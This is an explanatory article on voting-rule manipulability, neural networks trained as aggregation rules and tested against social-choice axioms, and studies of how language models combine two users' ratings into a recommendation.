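*Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) tested how easy different voting rules are to exploit in practice, which worst-case theorems don't show, by training over 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically. Each network played one voter in an election with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. It received that voter's utilities and partial information about the election, such as how many first places each candidate had or who would win each head-to-head contest. It then chose which ranking to submit, while everyone else voted honestly. The measure of success was the average gain over honest voting, as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates.

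| Rule | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Points by position | Easily manipulated |
| Plurality | Most first places | Easily manipulated |
| Black's | Condorcet winner, otherwise Borda | Shares Borda's weakness |
| Instant runoff | Eliminates the fewest first places | Resistant unless the manipulator knows every vote |
| Nanson | Eliminates below-average Borda scores | Manipulated in two of three types of election |
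| Stable Voting | Refines Split Cycle | Resistant with 11 voters, less so with 10 |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat | Among the two most resistant |
| Split Cycle | Ignores the narrowest win in each cycle | Among the two most resistant |

Neural networks could learn to exploit Borda knowing only who won each head-to-head contest, and they could be smaller than the networks needed to exploit Stable Voting. Borda himself said his method was "intended for only honest men". When voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks could not gain by misreporting preferences under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson.

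Computational difficulty was weak protection against misreporting. Finding a ranking that elects a chosen candidate under Nanson's rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but neural networks still learned to gain from misreporting under this rule in small elections. They captured a smaller share of the possible gain with six candidates than with three.

The dispatcher example fits this pattern. Honest voting under Minimax elects a, whose worst defeat is by only 20 votes. The 35 who rank a last could elect c by ranking c above b, but this would take at least 16 of them, compared with six people under Borda. The experiments did not include Copeland, Kemeny or groups of voters acting together, so they don't show how those rules compare or how well Minimax withstands an organised group.

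### Whether people do it, and when to pay for protection

Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the possibility that annotators amplify their own biases, and Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the answers in their data as sincere. Holliday and colleagues trained software, and cite experiments by Kube and Puppe (2009) for human behaviour under Borda. These studies therefore show what a strategic annotator could gain, but not how often real annotators try to misreport their preferences.

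Misreporting is probably more common among participants with an interest in the result. A crowdworker paid per label has little reason to care which response wins, and is more likely to answer carelessly than to misreport strategically. A food pantry that helps train the program that allocates its deliveries has a direct interest in the result, as does a political group invited to comment on a chatbot's answers. Developers could test for misreporting by telling a random half of participants that their answers will shape the system and the other half that they won't. If supporters of option a rank option b last much more often in the first group than in the second, they are probably voting tactically.

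Misreporting does not always harm the group. If the earlier ratings of the dispatcher's policies are comparable between people, the ten people's lie raises total utility from 430 to 500, because it makes Borda choose a, which has the higher total. Choosing a random stakeholder's favorite policy would remove the incentive to lie and give an expected total of 457, which is between the honest and manipulated Borda totals.

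A full guarantee of strategyproofness is hard to justify for a large pool of hired annotators who label randomly assigned pairs. Limiting how many answers each person gives, capping fitted weights, and keeping provisional results private are simpler measures that remove much of the opportunity to misreport. A more resistant rule is easier to justify when a few dozen people with known interests vote repeatedly on the same kind of decision. In that case, replacing Borda with Minimax or Split Cycle would make lying harder without letting one person's favourite decide the outcome, although predicted votes can more easily produce a wrong result under majority-based rules than under Borda.

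## Training a network to act as the voting rule, and testing what it learned

People designed Borda, Minimax and Split Cycle by specifying how to count the votes. Developers can instead train a neural network to take a preference profile as input and return one or more winners. Such a network is a learned aggregator, which is an aggregation rule fit to data. A reward model is also a learned aggregator, though its developers seldom set out to build a voting rule.

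One aim of training is to imitate a known voting rule. Developers generate many profiles, compute the winners under that rule, and adjust the network's answers to match them. This shows which rules a network can learn, and it could save time on slow rules such as Kemeny. So far, imitation has been less accurate for slow rules, where it would be most useful. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) describes a 2020 test with 20 alternatives and 25 voters, in which networks predicted Borda winners with up to 99 per cent accuracy but Kemeny winners with at most 85 per cent.

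The other aim is to find a new rule. Developers train the network toward a goal, such as high average welfare or few axiom violations, without giving it a list of correct winners. For welfare, they can generate artificial voters with known utilities, show the network only the voters' rankings, and train it to pick the alternative with the highest total utility.

A rule learned this way depends on the utilities the developers assumed. In the food-donation example, suppose each of the hundred stakeholders values their first choice at 1, their last at 0 and their second at s. The total utility is then 40 + 25s for policy a and 35 + 40s for b, so a is better if s is below one-third and b is better if it is above. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the network's answer depends on which values of s were common in training. If each voter's three utilities are independent and spread evenly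 between 0 and 1, they average 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 from first choice to last. These averages are equally spaced, like Borda's scores, so a perfectly trained network would reproduce Borda's rule.

### Turning a profile into numbers

A network needs numbers as input, so developers must convert each ranking into numbers. The usual method gives each place in a ranking its own row, with a 1 for the alternative in that place and a 0 for every other. The ranking a, b, c becomes 100 010 001, and b, c, a becomes 010 001 100. At nine numbers per ranking, the dispatcher's hundred stakeholders produce 900 numbers. Developers fill unused places with zeros so that one network can handle elections of different sizes. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report that numbering the alternatives 1, 2 and 3 instead works badly.

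The most basic kind of network, a multilayer perceptron, has separate weights for each of the 900 numbers. The first two stakeholders' top choices pass through different weights, so the winner may change if those stakeholders swap rankings. Training can make the weights more alike, but it can't guarantee anonymity.

An architecture called Deep Sets does guarantee it. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) uses it to learn an aggregation rule of the form

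$$\sigma\Big(\sum_i h(z_i)\Big)$$

where zᵢ is person i's vote. The function h turns every vote into a list of numbers in the same way, whoever cast it, and σ turns the total into a score for each alternative. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so exchanging two people's votes never changes the result, even before any training.

Familiar rules have this form. For Borda, h assigns 2, 1 and 0 points, the sums for the dispatcher's policies are 105, 110 and 85, and σ leaves them unchanged. For Copeland, h records which alternative the person prefers in each pair, the sums are the head-to-head totals, and σ counts the wins. Any other anonymous rule also fits, because h can mark which possible ranking a person holds, and the sum then counts the people who hold each one.

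Developers can also guarantee neutrality by using layers that treat all alternatives identically, or by running the network once for every way of renaming the alternatives, changing the names back, and averaging the outputs. The second method takes 120 runs with five alternatives. Averaging over every order of the voters is infeasible, since 55 voters can be listed in about 10⁷³ orders, so anonymity has to come from the architecture or the encoding.

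### What the early networks learned

Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2020), in *Voting*, trained networks to choose Condorcet, Borda or plurality winners. They found that with limited training data, a network's choices were closest to Borda's, whichever rule it had been trained on. Hornischer and Terzopoulou give an example with three alternatives and seven voters, in which a network trained on plurality winners agreed with plurality 86 per cent of the time and with Borda 95 per cent. Networks trained on elections with a Condorcet winner were closest to Borda with up to 1,000 examples and closest to Copeland with more. An organisation that trains a small network on a few hundred past votes may therefore get a rule close to Borda, whatever rule it used for those votes.

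In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) used Deep Sets and other architectures suited to unordered sets of voters. Their networks imitated rules based on positions, such as plurality and Borda, and rules based on pairwise contests, such as Copeland and Kemeny. The networks also learned nearly optimal rules for several welfare functions, and these rules still worked with numbers of voters and kinds of utility absent from training. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) described a network with built-in neutrality that matched Borda on every test profile and plurality on 92 per cent.

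### A test for axioms

Accuracy measures how often a network picks the right winners, but not whether it treats people alike. Equal treatment matters most when nobody knows the right answer, so Hornischer and Terzopoulou also report the share of profiles on which the network satisfies each axiom.

1. Choose a source of artificial profiles, and draw the number of voters and alternatives at random.
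2. Sample 400 profiles to which the axiom applies. The Condorcet principle, for example, applies only if there is a Condorcet winner.
3. Check the network's answer on each profile, changing the profile where the axiom requires it.
4. Report the share of profiles that pass, beside the network's accuracy.

| Axiom | A profile passes if |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | the winners stay the same in 50 random reorderings of the voters |
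| Neutrality | the winners change names correctly in 50 random renamings of the alternatives |
| Condorcet principle | the Condorcet winner is the only winner |
| Unanimity | no winner is an alternative that everyone ranks below some other one |
| Independence | no loser becomes a winner when voters' rankings are reshuffled without changing the order of that loser and a given winner |

Unanimity is weaker here than for full rankings, because it restricts only which alternative may win. Plurality satisfies this version, since an alternative that everyone ranks below another gets no first-place votes.

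The profiles came from four sources. In impartial culture, every voter draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. In the Mallows model, rankings cluster around a single reference order. In the Euclidean model, voters and alternatives are random points on a plane, and voters prefer nearer alternatives. In the urn model, each voter draws a ranking from an urn and returns it with extra copies, so later voters tend to repeat earlier ones.

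Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network, and a network that treated each ranking as a word and the profile as a sentence. The convolutional network, a type designed for images, processed the profile as a grid of pixels. The third network turned each word into a list of numbers and averaged the lists, so it was anonymous by design, for the same reason as Deep Sets.

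### Accurate networks that break the axioms

In the first experiment, the networks learned plurality, Borda and Copeland from about three million generated profiles each, with up to 77 voters and seven alternatives. Plurality was the easiest to learn and Copeland the hardest. When the word-based network learned plurality from impartial-culture profiles, it named exactly the right winners 95.4 per cent of the time but passed the neutrality test on only 80.5 per cent of profiles, although plurality passes on all of them. The other two kinds of network also failed many anonymity tests. These failures appeared with all three rules and all four sources of profiles.

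The strictness of the test explains part of the gap. A profile fails if even one of its 50 variants gives a wrong result, so if each variant independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of going wrong, 22 per cent of profiles would fail. Hornischer and Terzopoulou accept that the results can seem surprisingly good given this strictness, or surprisingly bad because such an accurate network should have learned the rule's symmetry. A failure means that the order in which the voters or the options were listed could have decided the stakeholders' vote.

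The networks did better on the other axioms. Every network passed every unanimity test. A network trained on plurality chose the Condorcet winner 79.75 per cent of the time, compared with 73.25 per cent for plurality itself. This fits the finding that networks drift towards Borda, which picks the Condorcet winner more often than plurality does.

### Adding examples of the axioms

One remedy is to add examples of the axiom to the training data. For example, if alternative a wins in a profile, developers can swap a and b throughout, label the new profile with b as the winner, and train on both profiles. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried this in two ways.

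First, they trained a network on ordinary profiles and copied it. They then trained one copy further on renamed or reordered variants of the profiles already used, and the other on the same number of fresh profiles. The variants did not reliably improve neutrality or anonymity more than fresh profiles did, and neutrality was nearly always worse for two of the three kinds of network. Accuracy also sometimes fell, by up to ten percentage points.

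The next experiment mixed fresh profiles and variants in every training batch. When fresh profiles made up less than 10 per cent of a batch, accuracy and neutrality were both poor. Above that level, accuracy hardly changed, and neutrality was usually best with no variants.

The variants still reduced the need for fresh data. The multilayer perceptron and the word-based network were nearly as accurate when one profile in ten was fresh and the rest were variants as when all were fresh. An organisation with few real ballots could add variants of them to its training data, but it would still need another way to guarantee equal treatment.

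### Training on the axioms themselves

In the third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained the network without giving it correct winners. They turned each axiom into a loss, a number that is zero when the network satisfies the axiom and grows as the network departs from it. The anonymity loss measures how much the output changes when the voters are reordered. The unanimity loss adds up the winning probability of each alternative that all voters rank below the same other alternative. Another loss penalises naming no winner, which would otherwise be an easy way to avoid breaking any axiom. Training minimises the sum of the chosen losses.

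The best network was the word-based one, trained only on the Condorcet, unanimity and no-winner losses, with its output averaged over all renamings. It was therefore anonymous and neutral by design. The table shows the percentage of impartial-culture profiles that passed each test. The table omits unanimity because every rule scored 100% on it, but the average includes it.

| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Independence | Average of five |
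|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 28.5 | 81.8 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Copeland | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 | 85.6 |
| Kemeny | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39.2 | 87.9 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |
| Multilayer perceptron, no averaging | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 39.5 | 77.1 |
| Word-based network, averaged | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 41.2 | 87.6 |

The word-based network has a higher average than plurality, Borda and Copeland, and about the same average as the best of the known rules. Small differences in the table mean little, because an independence score near 40 per cent estimated from 400 profiles can easily be off by five points. Hornischer and Terzopoulou therefore repeated the test five times for the network and the rules closest to it.

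| Source of profiles | Word-based network | Stable Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Euclidean | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| Mallows | 87.3 | 87.6 |
| Urn | 86.8 | 87.8 |

The network leads on two sources and trails on the other two. Its lead on impartial-culture profiles comes from passing the independence test 5.4 percentage points more often than Stable Voting, though it passes the Condorcet test 3.2 points less often. Whether that is an improvement depends on which axiom one cares about more. After another 20,000 training steps, the network passed every Condorcet test, but its independence score fell from 46 to 38.5 per cent. The score fell to 31.8 per cent after two more rounds, even though the last round also trained on independence directly.

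The learned rule is also new. Its set of winners differs from that of each known rule in the comparison at least 9 per cent of the time, about as often as Stable Voting and Borda differ from each other.

The main drawback is that nobody can explain the network's choices. In one profile with eight voters and five alternatives, Borda gives b 21 points and a 20, and Copeland and Stable Voting also choose b. The network chooses a because its output for a is 0.51, above the cut-off of 0.5, while its output for b is 0.49. The choice is defensible, since three voters rank a first and only one ranks b first. But those two outputs are the only explanation a supporter of b can get, whereas anyone can check a Borda count by hand.

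A developer who wants to correct one known fault can also start from a network that imitates an existing rule. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe DeepVoting, a 2024 project by Matone and colleagues, whose networks return a probability for each alternative. The project encoded the profile suitably and adjusted the output somewhat, which produced new rules that satisfied axioms better than the originals.

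### Choosing several winners

Some decisions need more than one winner, as when the charity must choose three of seven pantries for a weekly delivery route. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) trained networks to make this kind of choice. They measured the axiom violation rate, which is the share of axiom-profile pairs in which the chosen group breaks the axiom. They used 13 axioms, 50 voters per profile and 16 sources of artificial preferences.

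For each training profile, a program tried every group of the required size and picked the one that broke the fewest axioms. The network learned to predict that group. Its input was tables counting how many voters preferred each alternative to each of the others, and how many ranked it in each position. These counts don't record who cast which vote, so this rule is also anonymous.

Four of the axioms account for most of the differences between rules. The Condorcet axiom requires every member of the group to beat every non-member head to head, whenever such a group exists. The other three protect minorities:

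- Solid coalitions: with k places to fill, an alternative that at least 1/k of the voters rank first must be chosen.
- Dummett's condition: if a share of voters large enough for several places all put the same alternatives on top, one for each of those places, all of them must be chosen.
- Local stability: no 1/k of the voters may all prefer some rejected alternative to every chosen one.

The table gives violation rates in per cent for seven alternatives. Single transferable vote (STV) is the version of instant runoff for several winners.

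| Rule | All 13 axioms | Condorcet | Solid coalitions | Dummett | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Borda | 2.1 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| STV | 4.8 | 44.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fewest possible violations | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Random choice | 23.7 | 84.5 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 41.9 |

The learned rule has the lowest average of any practical rule that Caiata and colleagues tested. Its lead over Borda comes entirely from the majority axioms, above all the Condorcet axiom. Without that axiom, Borda would have the lower average, at 1.3 per cent against 1.7. Borda also breaks each of the three minority axioms in the table less often than the learned rule does. A charity that mainly wants to avoid shutting out small groups should probably choose STV, although STV's average is nearly three times the learned rule's.

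It is also unclear when anyone would need this network. Seven alternatives form at most 35 groups of a given size, so a program can check them all and reach the lowest possible rate, 0.9 per cent. Choosing ten of 100 alternatives allows about 17 trillion groups, which is too many to check, but then developers could not produce the training answers by checking every group either.

Caiata and colleagues also used a computer search to adjust Borda's points, which produces a rule short enough to write on an index card. On mixed profiles, the new points lowered the violation rate for five of the six group sizes and left the sixth unchanged. The average rate fell from about 2.2 to 1.9 per cent, closing more than half of the gap with the learned rule's rate.

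### What such tests can miss

A perfect score on 400 profiles does not prove that a network always satisfies the axiom. A network that failed on 0.75 per cent of profiles would have a 5 per cent chance of passing all 400 tests. At that rate, a program that made a thousand decisions a year could break the axiom seven or eight times. Rare failures also tend to occur on unusual profiles. For instance, the theoretical cases in which reward models contradict a unanimous preference involve carefully arranged responses, which random sampling would seldom produce.

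The profiles the test does find can also be unrepresentative. Under impartial culture, ten voters all rank a given pair of alternatives the same way only one time in 512. Nearly all the profiles in the unanimity test therefore have fewer than ten voters, so the perfect scores provide little direct evidence about larger groups.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a similar problem with learned auctions. To check whether bidders could gain by lying, developers have a program search for the most profitable lie. If the search is weak, it underestimates the gain, and the auction looks safer than it is. Random sampling is a similarly weak way to search for broken axioms. Developers could instead train a second network to find profiles on which the first one fails. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* takes this approach to tactical voting by training the rule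 against strategic voters.

Artificial voters also differ from real ones. Caiata and colleagues applied networks trained on a mixture of artificial sources to rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of real preference data. The learned rule broke 10.2 per cent of axioms on average, against 30.3 per cent for groups chosen at random. Its rate was therefore about a third of the random one, compared with about a fourteenth on artificial profiles. PrefLib has too few suitable profiles to train on, so developers can't easily fix this by switching to real data.

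An average over axioms can hide a disqualifying fault. A dictatorship passes every test of neutrality, unanimity and independence, so it would average at least 60 per cent on Hornischer and Terzopoulou's five axioms. The problem would show up only in its anonymity score. Developers should decide in advance which axioms a rule must never break, build those into the network's design, and use scores only for the rest.

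### Asking a language model to combine preferences

A language model can also act as the voting rule without any training for the task. When a user describes what two friends want and asks where they should all eat, the model's answer combines the friends' preferences. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 language models on decision problems, including decisions on behalf of others. Across the whole benchmark, models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing.

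Newer models can follow a stated rule much better, so what they do without one is the more pressing question. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested the two separately. In each case, two users rated five options, and the model had to recommend one. The ratings in one case were as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
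| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, so it wins if the rule is to add up the ratings. Option D wins under maximin, which researchers on group recommendations call "least misery", because its lower rating is higher than any other option's lower rating. Du's main test used 1,200 profiles on which these two rules disagree. Half had random ratings from 0 to 10, and half came from real film ratings on the website MovieLens.

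The test covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, each under three kinds of instruction. In the first, the user only asked for a joint recommendation. In the second, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences and, if reasonable methods led to different choices, to ask. In the third, the user told the model to pick a reasonable method itself and explain it briefly.

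When the user just asked for a recommendation, the models named a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. When the user kept control of the method, the models did so only once in 3,600 responses. They almost always set out which method led to which option and asked the user to choose. When the user handed over control, the models always named an option. When both users had the same favourite, the models recommended it in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, even if the user kept control of the method.

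Du also told the models to apply each rule to 250 of the profiles. They chose the correct option in all 1,500 trials, so they could do the arithmetic. But when they were not told which rule to use, the models differed in which one they followed. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the highest total; nearly all the rest matched maximin.

| Model | Random ratings, no instruction | Random ratings, model chooses | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, model chooses |
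|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

Tests on random ratings alone would suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol maximises the total, but that rule wrongly predicts almost half of its choices on films. Telling the models to choose a method moved Claude and Qwen towards the total but moved GPT away from it on random ratings. The instruction also asked for an explanation, so having to give reasons may have caused part of the shift.

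The models were not fully consistent either. When Du repeated an identical prompt, the recommendation changed in 8 per cent of cases for GPT, 20 per cent for Claude and 10 per cent for Qwen. If Claude had been choosing between the rules at random in its usual proportions, its recommendation would have changed about half the time, so something in the ratings apparently leads it to favour one rule on some profiles and the other rule on others. Presenting the same ratings as a choice of restaurant raised the figure to 15 per cent for GPT and 18 per cent for Qwen but left Claude's at 20.

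Du's cases involved two people, five options and explicit numbers, so the perfect score for following a stated rule may not hold for larger groups. Du describes 2025 tests by Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile in which language models' accuracy at this task depended on the group's complexity and on how the preferences were presented. The same researchers found that when nobody stated a rule, the models' explanations did not always match their recommendations, so an explanation is weak evidence of the method a model used. A model's own preferences, which Chawla and colleagues found to be inconsistent, may also influence its recommendations.

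Order can affect language models too. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe a 2024 study in which Yang and colleagues had language models vote and compared their votes with those of 180 human participants. The models' votes seemed to depend on the order of the options and even on the ID number assigned to each simulated voter. An aggregator with the same weaknesses would violate neutrality and anonymity.

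If the ratings are already numbers, a few lines of code can apply a stated rule without these problems. A language model is more useful for turning people's descriptions into ratings, or for showing them where reasonable rules disagree. Developers who still want the model to make the final choice can adapt the axiom test by exchanging the two users or relabelling the options. They should also repeat some prompts unchanged to measure how much the answers vary anyway, since only changes beyond that variation are evidence that the order or labels made a difference.
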